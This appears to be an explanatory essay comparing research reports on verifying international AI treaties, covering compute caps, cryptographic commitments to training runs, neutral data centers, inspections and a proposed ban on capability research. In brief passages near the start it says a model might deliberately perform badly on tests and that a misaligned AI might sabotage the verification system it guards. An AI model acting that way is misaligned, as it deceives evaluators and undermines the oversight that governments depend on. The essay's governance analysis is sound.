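States may also want to test each other's AI models. It is easier to prove that they tested the right model than to prove that the test revealed everything it can do. During a test, confidential computing can produce a digital fingerprint of the model and its code, which inspectors can compare with the fingerprint of the model in use. Scher and Thiergart consider this nearly solved in theory, though current chips may not be secure enough against a state. The test may still miss some of the model's abilities, because testers may not know how to bring them out, or because the developer or the model itself may deliberately make it perform badly. In March 2026 MIRI judged that AI capabilities were still improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

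Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifying many agreements is probably feasible, even at short notice, because giving inspectors access can often make up for immature technology. For example, inspectors can read the code if there is no secure way to check a training run remotely, and they can go and look at a chip if its reported location is unreliable. This access makes verification possible sooner, but it also makes an agreement harder to accept, because a government may regard its AI code as one of its most important secrets.

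The MIRI report also warns that its methods will probably fail against superintelligent AI. They were designed for adversaries like today's most capable states, which might assign 1,000 people and up to $1 billion to an important operation. With advanced AI, the same operation might have 100,000 AI workers at or above the level of human experts. Such systems might break the encryption that verification relies on or find new ways to make chips. AI could also help defenders, but defenders cannot quickly replace hardware that is already installed, and a misaligned AI might sabotage the system it was supposed to protect. This is a reason to reach an agreement before such systems exist.

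### From the report to a draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), a draft agreement that proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Two existing models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, each took at least four times the permitted amount. In the ten-site example above, the ban would raise the share of chip-hours that a state must verify from 90 to 99 percent.

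The 2024 report left open how many chips a state could have without monitoring. The draft sets the limit at the equivalent of 16 H100s in one place, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 percent of their peak rate, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for monitoring, and about five years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for a ban. A small unmonitored group of chips could therefore do a run that should have been monitored, but a state would have to combine many groups to do a banned run quickly. States would also move their chips into fewer declared data centers, according to MIRI's announcement of the same title.

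The draft relies less on new technology than the report does. In the 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart hoped that secure FlexHEGs might eventually make it unnecessary to know where chips are. In the draft, Scher and colleagues would first give inspectors continuing physical access and later develop on-chip mechanisms to reduce the number of visits. They argue that remote checks would probably fail if nobody knew where the chips were, since the owners could refuse to update the firmware. They also insist on finding existing chips, using intelligence, sales records, power monitoring and short-notice inspections.

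The draft's largest addition is a ban on some AI research. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²² FLOP could match today's runs of 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and monitoring would have to cover smaller and smaller groups of chips. The coalition would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade verification.

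Restrictions on research would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and they propose monitoring these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs they monitor, which would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. But researchers could hide a new idea until they were ready to use it.

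Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it now, though they acknowledge the political will does not exist. They also see early signs, such as OpenAI's o-series models, that developers are becoming less dependent on large training runs. If that continues, the FLOP limits will matter less, and the agreement will depend more on the research ban, the part inspectors would find hardest to check.

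## Can a state prove that it follows the rules without revealing its secrets?

MIRI's approach depends on access that governments may refuse to give. The openness that proves compliance may make a state less secure, a problem that Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. In much of their report, they look for ways around it.

The problem is older than AI. Saddam Hussein repeatedly obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq because he feared they would expose his security apparatus and that foreign powers would use the information to attack his regime. The harm an inspection does to a state depends on what it reveals beyond compliance and how much of that the other side already knows. A check that revealed only whether the state had complied would do no such harm. Some earlier researchers concluded that verifying AI agreements was politically infeasible, but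 Harack and colleagues point out that those researchers had not considered cryptographic methods, which might reveal little beyond compliance.

### Four assumptions and five kinds of agreement

Harack and colleagues deliberately make the problem hard. They assume that developers can split training across many data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve rapidly. They also assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work in detail.

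They assume more political effort. For each family of agreements, they judge whether states could verify an example today and whether states could do so after five years of serious effort.

| Family | Example | Today (2025) | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
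| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources | Work toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to dangerous computations | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules on data center computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

When one state gives another knowledge or chips, the main difficulty comes after the transfer. The sender has to accept some risk that the receiver will resell them or put them to military use. The receiver may also distrust the sender. When the United States considered sharing technology to secure Pakistan's nuclear weapons, the Pakistani government worried that the technology might let the Americans prevent Pakistan from using the weapons.

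Pooling resources is easier because a joint institution normally tells its members what it does with their contributions. The European Coal and Steel Community pooled industries that were central to its members' security and prosperity.

Under an emergency agreement, states would need a detailed view of each other's computations, and perhaps a way to shut them down. An adversary could misuse the shutdown mechanism in a war. If several states could veto a shutdown, the mechanism might rarely work, much like the United Nations Security Council.

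Rules on data center computations, such as a cap on training runs, change the most in the table, from "No" to "Yes". The "Yes" depends on a system that nobody had built when the report came out.

### Checking one training run

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP and bans training on instructions for making biological weapons. A state declares a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s about two weeks. It wants to prove that the run followed both rules without showing anyone its data, code or finished model.

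Before the run, inspectors examine the hardware in the state's data center and in a neutral data center. The parties build and guard the neutral center together, preferably in a country not closely aligned with either side. Both sites have a monitored boundary so nobody can move data in or out unnoticed.

During the run, hardware in the state's data center produces cryptographic commitments to the training data, the code, the settings and the model at successive stages. A simple commitment is

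c = H(r, d),

where d is the data, r is a random number that stops anyone from testing guesses about d, and H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string. The Verifier receives c right away but cannot work backward to d. With SHA-256, a common hash function, c is only 32 bytes long, however large the dataset. A cheating state might want two datasets with the same string, one to train on and one to show. Finding such a pair would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, nearly 70 trillion times the number of operations in the training run.

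After the run, the state encrypts the full record and sends it to the neutral data center. Computers there recalculate the strings and compare them with the ones the Verifier already holds. If the state has removed even one document from the training data, the strings will not match.

The Verifier's tests then run on the record. One test could add up the operations, another could search the data for forbidden material, and a third could repeat parts of the training to confirm that it produces the declared model. The Verifier can keep the details of its tests secret so that the state cannot prepare for them. Both sides learn whether the run passed, and the neutral data center deletes the record.

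Repeating parts of the training takes computing power. A neutral data center with 1,000 H100s could repeat 1 percent of this run in about 35 hours. To repeat 1 percent of everything a state runs, it would need one chip for every hundred the state uses, or 10,000 chips for a state with a million.

If the check comes only after training, a cheating state will already have its forbidden model. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping the chips locked until the training plan has passed a check. Alternatively, the hardware could encrypt the finished model with one key from each side, so the state could not use it until the Verifier released its key. But then the Verifier could delay one of its rival's most valuable projects, which a government might find as hard to accept as losing a secret.

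The tests could also leak information. If the Verifier can choose the questions, 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility out of a million. The state will therefore want to read the test code, while the Verifier will want to hide some of it. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side could run tests on whatever the other side hides, perhaps using open-source tests that both trust. They leave open whether this would solve the problem.

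If the automated tests give an unclear answer, the two sides could send in a human assessor to examine the data under tight control and report only yes or no, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides could see from outside. Microsoft and Huawei set a partial precedent by letting governments examine source code in controlled facilities. But an assessor who saw very sensitive data would remember it, and might have to live in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most cases.

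The system could only verify rules that software can test, and it may not work for AI that uses outside tools such as the internet, because those tools can carry data in and out. AI agents now use the internet routinely, so this is a serious gap for rules on how states use AI, though it matters less for a cap on training.

### Where the commitments come from

A commitment proves that the state has revealed the same data it committed to, but not that the chips used those data. The scheme therefore depends on the hardware that makes the commitments, and Harack and colleagues consider two options.

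One method is confidential computing, which NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips already offer. Each chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement of which code it is running. The technology lets customers run computations on rented chips without the chips' owner seeing their data. Under a treaty, however, the owner is a state that may want to forge the signed statement.

The other option is to put new devices on the network that connects the chips. Each device would save a full copy of the traffic for the state and send the Verifier a stream of commitments. Chips within a pod exchange too much data to record, so the devices would record only the traffic entering and leaving each pod. This option could work with older chips that lack confidential computing. If neither side trusted the other's device, each could install its own and check that the two produced the same commitments,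 but only the state's device would keep the data.

A state could use both options at once, and a cheater would then have to defeat two systems. But the two are not fully independent, because both rely on the neutral data center, which needs confidential computing or something like it. That technology should be safer there because both sides guard the building. If it proves too weak even under guard, network devices in the state's own data center will not solve the problem.

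Harack and colleagues are doubtful about adding new verification features to AI chips. Companies such as NVIDIA and Huawei might have to cooperate, and the new chips would take years to replace the old ones. The other side would also have to believe that the chips had no hidden functions. A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and no known method can check them all without destroying the chip. Even if inspectors cut open dozens of chips and found nothing, the chips they left intact might be different. They could watch the chips being made instead, but then they would see some of the industry's most valuable trade secrets.

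Off-chip devices avoid much of this. A device that records network traffic or measures power has a narrow job and may not need the most advanced manufacturing. The two sides could make it together in an older factory, or keep it simple enough to inspect afterward. Harack and colleagues think states might be able to design, build and install such devices in as little as several months.

The argument against new on-chip features also applies to confidential computing. A Chinese official cannot confirm that an American-designed chip lacks a back door, whether its security features are new or old. Existing features have the advantage of being available now, but they are no easier to inspect.

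### Inspectors, staff and spies

Commitments cover only the hardware that produces them. An extra rack or a hidden cable could carry forbidden work without leaving a trace, and someone with physical access could alter a device or steal its key. Harack and colleagues therefore want inspectors to check all the hardware and its connections at the start, and to return for repairs, for random checks and when the Verifier requests it. Between visits, cameras and other sensors would watch for tampering. This becomes harder as electronics shrink, since a small drone might be able to carry in a hidden transmitter.

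These visits should reveal few secrets, because a person walking through a data center mostly sees what inspectors come to check, such as the layout and the inventory. Under the INF Treaty, states accepted inspections of much more sensitive places. Labor is the bigger problem, because AI chips often fail and an inspector may have to be present whenever someone replaces one inside a sealed pod.

For militaries that don't want to reveal where their chips are, Harack and colleagues propose small data centers in shipping containers. Inspectors would check and seal a container, then the military would move it to a secret location, where the container would keep sending commitments. But the Verifier might find it by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and noting when the container's sensors reacted. Shielding and less precise sensors could help, but Harack and colleagues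 call the idea highly speculative.

None of this would reveal an undeclared data center, so the Verifier would still need satellites and spies to find one. Harack and colleagues would have intelligence agencies check that declarations are true and complete, but do not expect them to follow every computation in a rival's data centers.

They also give staff interviews only a supporting role. When the stakes are high, a cheating state can keep anyone who knows about a violation away from the interviewers, or employ only loyal people on the secret project. One remedy would be to take a designated group of employees to a neutral place regularly and offer them and their families permanent sanctuary. The Verifier would still have to trust that the state had put the right people in the group. But states can set up interviews quickly and could use them while engineers build the hardware.

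### Why weapons are harder

Autonomous weapons are harder to inspect than data centers because they move, and because almost any detail of their design might help an enemy develop countermeasures. Inspectors can learn what they need about a data center, which stays in one place, without learning how to defeat it in battle.

To prove that the AI in a drone cannot fire the drone's weapon, a state would have to show inspectors the hardware and probably repeat the demonstration for every drone of that type. Even then, a computer elsewhere could send the order to fire. The state could instead show that the drone has too little computing power for full autonomy, but that would also expose the drone's design.

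A state could also break rules about which AI model a weapon may use by loading a different model after inspectors had tested the approved one and watched engineers install it. Hardware that accepted only the approved model could prevent this, but it would block the updates that militaries often need. An enemy might also capture the weapon and copy the model.

After a war, it might be possible to check how a state had used its weapons. Each weapon would log its actions and send out cryptographic commitments to the log, and the state would reveal the logs later, perhaps after several years. That might deter some abuses, but a rival would not learn whether the state was currently complying. It would also be extremely hard to turn the laws of war into tests that software could run. Harack and colleagues therefore expect verification to remain "Limited" even after five years of work.

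### How soon could the system work?

The estimate of several months applies to off-chip devices, not to a working treaty. Harack and colleagues say that a crash program could make verification politically workable at a few key data centers in about a year, and that a more robust system covering more chips would take one to three years of intense effort.

Their own caveats make even that look optimistic. NVIDIA did not design confidential computing on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Harack and colleagues also cite research from 2025 on this kind of hardware's limited resistance to such attacks, and on a way to extract data by measuring a chip's power use 1,000 times a second. Confidential computing generally gives much weaker assurance against someone who can physically reach the machine, as a state always can in its own data center. The scheme could not rely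 on the chips alone, but constant monitoring would help.

The neutral data center is a bigger uncertainty. Both sides would send it some of their most valuable secrets, which would make it an obvious target. When the report came out, experts did not believe that any civilian AI data center could withstand a serious cyberattack by a capable state. Disconnecting the site from outside networks would make it safer but harder for the two sides to monitor remotely. Harack and colleagues say it is not yet clear that anyone can build such a facility. Their "Yes" for data center rules therefore seems too confident, and "Probably, if a neutral data center is possible" would fit their evidence better.

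Harack and colleagues point to December 2024 work by OpenMined, which develops privacy software, as a practical example of using secure hardware for cooperative AI evaluation. Cooperative evaluation is an easier setting than a treaty between rivals with large intelligence agencies. The network-based system did not exist in July 2025, but the 2026 paper *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* has since proposed hardware for recording what enters and leaves a group of AI chips.

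Mauricio Baker and colleagues published *Verifying International Agreements on AI* in the same month as the Oxford report. It draws on 18 expert interviews and covers rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. It describes six layers of verification:

- security features in the chips
- devices that intercept network traffic
- sensors that measure things such as power use
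- whistleblower programs
- staff interviews
- national intelligence

The two reports largely agree. Baker and colleagues also think that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI while protecting secrets, and that off-chip devices could be the best way to adapt existing chips. Miles Brundage co-wrote both reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two entirely separate teams would be.

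Baker and colleagues give people a larger role. They write that each layer, including the three that rely on people, could verify compliance on its own if states fully implemented it. Harack and colleagues do not think an agreement should depend on personnel alone. That caution seems justified, since Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of all three personnel-based layers as unclear. A whistleblower program, for example, depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

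Baker and colleagues are the more cautious about the technology. They expect that states will probably be able to get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until there is substantial progress on a list of research problems. In their summary, success depends on that progress rather than on a number of years. The strongest network devices would need redesigned hardware next to the chips, which could take longer than several months. The list also includes working out from the recorded traffic whether a group of chips ran only the declared work, so engineers might finish the recording devices before anyone knows how to interpret the recordings.
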